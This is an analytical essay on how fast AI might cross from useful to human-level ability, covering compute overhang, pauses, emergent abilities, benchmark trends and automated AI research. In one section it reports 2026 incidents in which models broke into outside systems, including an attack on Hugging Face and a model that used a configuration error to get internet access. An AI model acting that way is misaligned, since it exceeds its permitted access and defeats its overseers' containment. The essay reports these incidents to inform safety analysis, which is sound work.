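A company under pressure from rivals may prefer to use all its compute. In Gan's model, research speeds up with the square root of research compute and as the models themselves improve. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists. Under the same equations, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to spending half its compute on research makes this transition in about 11 months once it resumes. It finishes about five months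 later than it would have without the pause, but has seven fewer months with the intermediate systems. Ability still rises continuously, because Gan treats compute as an input to the pace of research and leaves out the size of individual runs. Adding the idle chips to a single training run would make the change more abrupt.

Altman's argument is strongest against a pause that ends all at once, with no agreement about what comes next. Rules that limit how much larger each run may be than the last would lead developers to build the intermediate systems that a sudden restart would skip. Governments could also limit chip production, which depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so that less hardware would accumulate during the pause.

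Overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce, because the accumulated chips can cause a jump during the pause as well as after it. Gan (2026) argues this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a scenario in which two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop at their current levels but keep adding computers. If the country behind secretly breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of pause it needs only 5.7 months, because it has far more compute to cheat with. This leaves less and less time to respond, and in Gan's central example the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. These numbers rest on assumptions and are not estimates of any real country, but the shrinking response time follows from the growth of compute alone.

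### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

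Much of OpenAI's other work continued during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products. Nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped adding chips. At 5x growth a year, a company's compute grows about 6% in two weeks. Even if the big run waited six weeks, the increase was about 20%, or 0.08 OOMs, which is less than half of an ordinary two-month step.

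Soon afterwards, on September 3, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Astra was already in training before the pause, and the run that OpenAI had held back was for later versions, so the pause did not cause this improvement. The improvement in pretraining also began several models earlier, with GPT-5.3. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the year's faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

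OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, and training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

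Anthropic's measures were also partial. In April it froze all changes for about a month to the environments where its models practise tasks, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review. In November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

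Agents at OpenAI kept improving throughout this period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, although the pause probably lowered the September figure. OpenAI estimates that the ongoing monitoring required by the new safeguards adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. Even if that applied to a whole training run, it would set the company back by only about three and a half weeks of growth at the central speed.

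These pauses were too short to test what a year of overhang would do. They are better evidence on whether companies can restart gradually. OpenAI reviewed its workloads one by one, prioritized safety research, and ran small training jobs before the large one. Anthropic reopened its environments in batches. Both had only a tiny reserve of unused chips, so they lost little by going slowly. After a longer pause, a company would gain much more by using all its unused chips at once.

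By late November neither company had announced a general halt. On November 22 Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a common level of ability until they can monitor their models better. He suggested the pretraining score as one measure of that level, among others. Such a limit has no fixed end date, and chips would accumulate for as long as it lasted. At 5x a year, two years would add 1.4 OOMs, more than enough to cross a narrow window in one run. If the limit applied only to pretraining, companies could use the extra chips for reinforcement learning instead. That would leave fewer chips in reserve for the first run after the limit ended, but the models would have kept getting stronger in the meantime.

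## New methods and sudden gains in ability

Frequent training runs and a steady supply of chips keep effective compute growing smoothly, but Christiano's reply also depends on ability rising smoothly with compute. Ability could still jump in two ways. Researchers could find a method that gets far more out of every FLOP, which would suddenly increase effective compute. Or an ability could be absent over a wide range of compute and then appear within a narrow one, with no change of method.

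### Methods that multiply effective compute

If a new method lets developers reach the same ability with m times less compute, their next run gains log₁₀ m orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute on top of the usual growth. A method that needs ten times less compute adds 1 OOM, which would cross a 1-OOM window in one step but only a quarter of a 4-OOM window. The method would have to be 10,000 times as efficient as the old one to cross all 4 OOMs at once.

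In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's largest advantage over the LSTM was worth about 1.5 OOMs, or 15 months at the central speed of 1.2 OOMs a year. Since that advantage grew with scale, developers probably gained it gradually as they trained larger models. The central speed already includes an average flow of new methods, so only an unusually good one would count as a jump.

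The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that most technologies improve smoothly because they consist of many smaller innovations, and engineers can usually get fairly good results without some of them. For example, the arquebus, an early gun, was slower and less accurate than a crossbow, but it was easier to use and did more damage, and better guns followed one at a time.

The essay describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes a technology doesn't work until all its parts are in place. If the Manhattan Project had been able to enrich uranium but not to simulate an implosion, the uranium would have been mostly useless. In other cases few people are trying, so one team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight.

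The second exception hardly fits an industry that spends nearly $1 trillion a year. The case for a jump therefore depends on human-level thought being like the nuclear bomb, whose parts achieve little separately. Christiano made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars or solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky expected something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer was as good an example for his view as the bomb. Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation was turning into an industry by then.

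Another argument for a jump is that intelligence comes down to one fairly simple idea. If nobody has found the idea yet, finding it could bring an enormous gain at once. If deep learning is already that idea, further progress would come mostly from more hardware, which usually brings gradual gains. AI Impacts considers the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if someone showed that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

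### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, at least on measures people care about. It had verified around five such advances and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its search. The 2007 jump in chess was smaller, at a little over five years of progress.

But a jump of less than ten years could be enough for AI to skip the window. At 1.2 OOMs a year, ten years of progress is 12 OOMs, which is wider than the widest window Davidson considers plausible. A jump the size of the one in chess would be 6 OOMs, enough to cross his central window of 4 OOMs, and a ten-month jump would cross a 1-OOM window. Small jumps are presumably more common than large ones, so the rarity of ten-year jumps is less reassuring than it sounds, especially if the window is narrow.

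Davidson gives roughly a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity near human level. Even if every such jump led to a takeoff of less than a year, his 15% probability of a takeoff that short would rise only to about 20%. His overall estimate is 25%, so he must also be allowing for smaller jumps or something else.

### Go and chess

Yudkowsky has long cited DeepMind's Go programs as a break in the trend, and Christiano worked through the numbers with him. Go programs gained about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. A stone is one extra move that the stronger player gives the weaker at the start. The first version of AlphaGo was 4 to 5 stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computation during play, so the gain was close to the old trend.

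Later versions of AlphaGo were ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind's self-taught version was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012. At the previous rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five. Christiano reduced this 11-year lead by at least two years for extra hardware during play, and by some more because a program's games against itself exaggerate its progress. That left a lead of 7 to 9 years, but taking everything into account he settled on about 10, twice his first guess. His estimate puts Go at AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

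Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because he suspected that someone could try one measure after another in hindsight until the result seemed predictable. He thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap on any reasonable scale. Christiano thought low investment explained most of the jump, since hardly anyone had put serious money into computer Go before DeepMind. The jump in chess, which had decades of engineering behind it, was about half as large. We would expect this difference if Christiano were right, though two games can't establish a pattern.

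AlphaZero also played chess and shogi with one method, and some people consider that breadth the real jump. AI Impacts has heard this claim but has not investigated it. It asks whether anyone had previously tried hard to build one system for many games, because a jump on a measure nobody was working on is not very informative. The argument from general pretraining depends most on breadth, so this gap in the evidence is unfortunate.

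### Abilities that appear at a threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing until training compute reaches a certain level, then rises well above chance. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models began to improve at about 10^23 FLOP.

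Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that PaLM would fail.

These jumps look less abrupt when plotted against time instead of compute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports earlier results in which a 13-billion-parameter model got 8% of three-digit additions correct and a 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. For GPT-3, those two sizes are 1.1 OOMs apart in training compute, or 11 months at 1.2 OOMs a year. Nobody had trained a model between those sizes, so the graph cannot show how gradually the ability arrived.

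The thresholds were also spread out. In Wei and colleagues' list of abilities that need only a few examples in the prompt, they run from 1.3 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 OOMs. One entry, the MMLU test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, does favour simultaneous crossing. Models did no better than guessing up to about 10^22 FLOP and clearly better at 3 to 5 × 10^23, so their average score across subjects rose above chance within about 1.5 OOMs. But doing better than guessing is a long way from human level, and progress to that level may not be as abrupt.

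Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the gains look sudden because of how researchers score the answers. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial success. In an addition example from Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, an answer wrong by one digit scores no better than one wrong by billions. When Schaeffer applied equally harsh scoring to image models, which nobody had described as having emergent abilities, their abilities also appeared to jump suddenly.

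Suppose a task has several steps, a model must get every step right, and its error rate per step halves each time effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude.

| Extra effective compute | Steps right | 5-step tasks right | 20-step tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 OOMs | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 1 OOM | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 1.5 OOMs | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 2 OOMs | 97.5% | 88% | 60% |
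| 2.5 OOMs | 98.75% | 94% | 78% |

Success on single steps improves gradually. A researcher who tests only 20-step tasks sees almost no success at first, and then a rise from 1% to 60% over 1.5 OOMs. Even that rise takes 15 months at the central speed.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They found that a finer measure, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, improved even where the usual scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the sudden gains, because models also improved abruptly on tasks that only require choosing between options and have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

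Customers who pay only for nearly flawless work apply a standard as strict as a benchmark's, so demand may still arrive all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is therefore strongest as a claim about prediction. People can see the rise coming if they track the accuracy of single steps rather than only finished tasks.

### The state of the dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned.

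Berti and colleagues object to Schaeffer's partial-credit measure, which counts how many pieces of text must be edited to turn the model's answer into the right one. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, the measure counts one small edit, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also find the criterion for an emergent ability too strict. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on Schaeffer's scale of abruptness, where the cut-off for emergence is 100.

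Several newer experiments find sharp changes even with continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe one by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the training mix. The change appeared in the prediction error, so harsh scoring cannot explain it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism and so uses continuous internal measures, but still reports discontinuous behaviour.

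Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in Berti's survey, offer an explanation that makes both sides partly right. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the threshold size, each run either learned the task or failed, while the share of runs that learned it rose smoothly with size.

If the same holds for frontier models, it matters a good deal, because a developer may train only one model at each scale. If a run has a 40% chance of acquiring some ability, one developer could easily fail and then succeed on the next attempt, which would look like a jump. With five developers at the same scale, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, so the field would probably get the ability early, from one company, while its rivals appeared to be stuck. However, Zhao and colleagues worked with very small models,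 and nobody has repeated a frontier run 200 times to test whether the same holds.

Sun and Wang (2025) analysed more than 5,000 openly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Berti and colleagues report performance curves that rise, flatten and sometimes fall with model size. However, fitting one curve to many models can hide jumps, because the combined curve will slope gradually if the models cross a threshold at different sizes.

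*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a definition of emergence from the science of complex systems. Under this definition, a jump in a score is not enough, and researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the new behaviour. This may be the better definition for science, but takeoff depends more on whether many abilities arrive together, and data that track the best models over time are more useful for judging that.

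### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its clearest jump in recent years came with the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released in September 2024 and scores 135.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, scores 130.0.

At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, the 5.9-point step equals about one year of progress. But the best score had risen by only about 3.3 points a year since GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and at that rate the step equals 1.8 years. Three months of progress would have happened anyway, so the surprise is slightly smaller at either rate.

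The full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Together, the two steps added 12.3 points in six months, equal to two to nearly four years of earlier progress. That is still smaller than the jump in chess. But Ho and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grew by about 0.9 OOMs a year before the spring of 2024, so the two steps were equivalent to roughly 2 to 3 OOMs. A gain of that size could have taken AI from the bottom to the top of a 1-OOM window with at most one release in between, but it would have covered only part of a 4-OOM window.

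The new method produced a sudden jump in the index, which then rose steadily but faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI gives a similar rate, 14 points a year, for the whole period since September 2024. The trend shows no second break from Astra's size or from the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining.

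METR's 50% time horizon is closer to a measure of real work. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, only about a third of a doubling.

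METR's table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and a little over six months for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are about four months. The next table shows how long it would take to go from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | To a working week (40 hours) | To a working month | To a working year |
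|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 9 months | 24 months | 4 years |

In March 2026, METR measured the length of task that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete with a 50% success rate at "at least 16 hours", or about two days of work. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach a month of work by about May 2027 without any sudden jump.

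METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough. Its reliable measurements therefore ended in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's tasks could not have shown whether a later model had doubled on schedule or jumped from 16 hours to 200. The smoothness of the series is evidence about tasks of up to two working days, but the disagreement is mostly about longer ones.

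### Smooth averages and abrupt benchmarks

Scores on individual tests can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must discover by acting in them, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3.

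Astra's score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, the Foundation measured 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model therefore gained 37 points without another training run. If small additions can help as much with paid work, a model could become considerably more capable months after its release, with no change in anyone's training compute.

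An index that averages many benchmarks can rise smoothly even if each benchmark rises abruptly. Suppose each benchmark goes from 10% to 90% within half an OOM, and the midpoints of these rises are spread evenly across 4 OOMs. Between two models 0.2 OOMs apart, a benchmark in the middle of its rise gains about 41 points, while the average gains only about 5.

Simultaneous crossing would remove this protection. If the midpoints all lay within half an order of magnitude, the average would gain about 31 points between the same two models, nearly as much as a single benchmark would. A steady rise in Epoch's index is therefore some evidence that the abilities it covers have not been crossing together. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the index covers what benchmark authors chose to test, and because on the abrupt view the crossings would cluster near human level, where few past models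 have been.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried for a long time to find a near-term question on which they disagreed, and ended up with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a final probability of 8% that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits, and 4% that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano treated as 16%.

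In 2024 Google DeepMind came close with a pair of specialised systems that solved four of the six problems but needed two to three days of computation (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*). In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced the same result for its own model. A commenter on the bet notes that Christiano confirmed the outcome. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and no system solved the sixth, which was the hardest by his definition.

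Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Had no AI won gold, the update towards Christiano would have been only about 10%. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a win would perhaps raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He added that the change would be somewhat smaller if gold came in only some of the years and without the hardest problem, which is what happened.

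Christiano also said the bet did not test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, because in 2022 there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in theorem proving, and the field had little economic value. A commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%, and many of them presumably did not share Yudkowsky's views on takeoff. By July 2025, in a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano acknowledged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

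The gold-medal results of AI models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad do not suggest a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve was rated 50. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concludes that the main advance was in reliability, since the new models had a single attempt and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

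## AI that speeds up AI research during the crossing

Effective compute has recently grown by about 1.2 OOMs a year, but that rate may increase during the crossing. Much of the growth comes from research, and AI systems inside the compute window will do part of that research. If their help speeds up the rest of the crossing, AI could go from useful to human level very quickly, even without a jump in compute or ability.

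### The simplest calculation

Suppose AI can do a fraction *a* of the work in AI research, quickly and cheaply enough that people can put all their effort into the rest. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if AI does 90% of it, ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

If a rises evenly from 0.2 at the bottom of the window to 1 at the top, then 1 − a, the fraction of its usual time that each small stretch takes, falls evenly from 0.8 to 0. Its average is 0.4, so the whole crossing takes 0.4 of its usual time. A 4-OOM window takes 1.3 years instead of 3.3.

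In that calculation, AI speeds up everything that increases effective compute, including raising money and building data centres. AI will probably help much sooner with algorithms, which contribute 0.5 of the 1.2 OOMs a year. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, effective compute grows by 0.7 + 0.5/(1 − a) OOMs a year, and the crossing takes about 1.9 years.

The factor 1/(1 − a) applies if AI's output on its tasks only keeps pace with people's output on theirs. Davidson expects far more AIs than people, so AI could produce much more on its tasks, until the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. He guesses that with unlimited AI labour the speed-up could reach 1/(1 − a)³. Research would then go between two and eight times as fast when AI can do half the tasks.

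| What AI speeds up | 1-OOM window | 4-OOM window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| Algorithms, by 1/(1 − a) but at most threefold | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| Algorithms, by 1/(1 − a) | 6 months | 1.9 years |
| Everything, by 1/(1 − a) | 4 months | 1.3 years |
| Algorithms, by 1/(1 − a)³ | 2 months | 9 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the time it takes to train each model, and any delay before researchers make good use of a new system, all of which would lengthen the crossing. The starting speed is also uncertain, because developers were already getting some help from AI when they achieved 1.2 OOMs a year. If that rate already includes the 25% gain from *a* = 0.2, speeding up everything gives 1.7 years for the wide window instead of 1.3.

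AI's help also makes the crossing speed up as it proceeds. In the 1.3-year version, the first 2 OOMs take a year and the last 2 take four months. The final 0.4 OOMs take five days, which is less time than it takes to train a frontier model, so the formula cannot hold to the end. Limiting the gain to threefold makes the end much less abrupt but adds only about four months to the 1.9-year crossing, because most of the time is spent in the early part, where AI helps least.

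The gap in effective compute between successive models also widens as the pace rises. When AI does 80% of the work on algorithms, effective compute grows by 3.2 OOMs a year, so two training runs that end two months apart differ by about 0.5 OOMs instead of 0.2.

This route to an abrupt takeoff works only if systems partway across the window are already very useful, at least to AI researchers. That fits badly with the premise that AI below the top of the window changes little.

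### Davidson's full model

Davidson's simulation models the same loop in more detail. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in algorithm research, chip research, and the production of goods and services. Better algorithms and chips raise effective compute directly, while higher output pays for larger training runs.

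He assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do 40% of the tasks in research on algorithms and chips. He also limits the gains, because some work needs machines or experiments that thinking can't replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI, with no extra equipment, would speed up research on chips about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold.

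With his best guesses and no automation, the simulation takes about 12 years to cross the 4-OOM gap. His toy model gives eight years because it leaves out some bottlenecks on human investment. Automation cuts the 12 years to about five, and he finds that it generally makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. The simplest calculation above happens to give the same factor, although it leaves out both diminishing returns and the extra output from abundant AI labour, which push the result in opposite directions.

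The distribution is wide. The table shows the simulated results for takeoffs that finish by 2100, next to Davidson's own view.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own view is more spread out for two reasons. He adds a chance of jumps, which the simulation cannot produce, and this makes very short takeoffs more likely. He also expects delays in gathering data and deploying AI, which make takeoff about 30% longer in general.

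In the simulations where the crossing takes less than a year, the gap is usually narrow and developers can still move many more of the world's chips into the largest run. In some of them, AI already does much of the research when the crossing starts. The median crossing is shorter than the five years in his best-guess case because the median gap is narrower and because some simulations make AI research much easier to automate than other work.

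The simulated acceleration comes late. In the median case, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. These rates don't indicate how close we are now, because Davidson deliberately started from slow progress in algorithms. Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5x a year is a doubling every nine months, which is already faster than the simulated rate two years before full automation.

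The simulation also treats algorithms and compute as the only inputs to AI. Davidson notes that takeoff would take longer if the necessary data or training environments are slow to build, and could be faster if developers can produce them quickly.

### When software progress feeds on itself

Chips and spending keep growing throughout Davidson's simulation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI can do all the work of AI research. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

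Doubling AI's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. But the next improvement is harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Which effect is larger depends on what economists call r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of effort makes efficiency four times as high, so there are four times as many automated researchers. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, and the larger workforce finishes it in half the time. If r is 1, the workforce only doubles, so each doubling of effort takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows 1.4-fold, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before and progress slows. In general, each doubling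 takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, if researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

Eth and Davidson compared the speed of software progress in several areas with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given result fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation.

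People at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write that paper, as did the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call the evidence preliminary, and the estimates of r rely on limited data and simplified models.

The crossing could be fast even if r is below 1. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down, but AI could still make research several times faster for a while, and the stock of chips will probably keep growing. The 1.9-year crossing in the first table needs only a rising share of automated work, with physical compute growing at the usual rate. The condition r > 1 therefore matters more for how far the acceleration goes after AI reaches human level than for how fast the crossing is.

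When r is above 1, the standard equations predict infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks something will stop the real process before then. One limit is the generation time, which is the time from one model, through the research it does, to the next model. If the generation time cannot keep shrinking towards zero, progress can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a finite date.

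That limit does not guarantee a gradual crossing. Suppose a new generation comes every three months, the first gains 0.3 OOMs, and each later one gains twice as much as the one before. After a year the total is 4.5 OOMs, enough to cross a 4-OOM window. The only intermediate systems are at 0.3, 0.9 and 2.1 OOMs. The graph never becomes vertical, but the last step covers almost half the window. Ord himself warns that larger steps between releases would leave society without the chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

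### Efficiency and capability

A large number of weak researchers cannot always replace a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, under the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research output it produces on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it.

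An explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold research back. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, AI that can do half of them could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute to run it. Davidson's formula gives eightfold for the same case. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so AI gets less done on each.

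An intelligence explosion requires the returns to research on capability and on efficiency to both be above 1. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ widely. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either could prevent an explosion that the model allows.

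If efficiency is the weaker side, AI might learn to do nearly all research tasks before companies can run enough copies to speed up research much. A crossing in ability could then be quick without setting off a much faster one in the years after.

### Experiments, data and training time

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small experiments, but nobody knows how well this will keep working. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, researchers who run only small experiments would miss many of the best ideas.

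Training time is the other main obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss. They argue that better algorithms would help with both obstacles, because such improvements have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. Companies can also keep improving one model after pretraining instead of starting again. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more, which matters especially for a narrow window. In the first table, AI's help typically cuts the crossing of a 1-OOM window from ten months to between four and seven, which leaves time for only one or two such runs.

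A shortage of data may slow some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning on checkable problems can make up for some of the shortage. AI research also suits this method because an agent can quickly test a change and measure the result, while biology often depends on slow, expensive experiments.

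*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models a case in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at programming and mathematics, while the abilities that matter to most of the economy are still limited by a lack of data. The feedback would then widen the gaps between domains. This weakens the argument for an abrupt takeoff from general pretraining, because that argument requires many domains to reach human level together. However, the paper acknowledges that AI that got far ahead in a few fields might discover methods that help in the others.

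An acceleration can also be short because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that step used no compute, the total would only halve. The paper calls such an acceleration a growth spurt. The spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the other step. A growth spurt of one or two orders of magnitude would still be enough to cross a narrow window.

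### What the laboratories measure

Nearly all the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from companies that sell AI. As Chan and colleagues report, Anthropic says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also has an index of AI-led research, for which it used its own models to rate the work. The index measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

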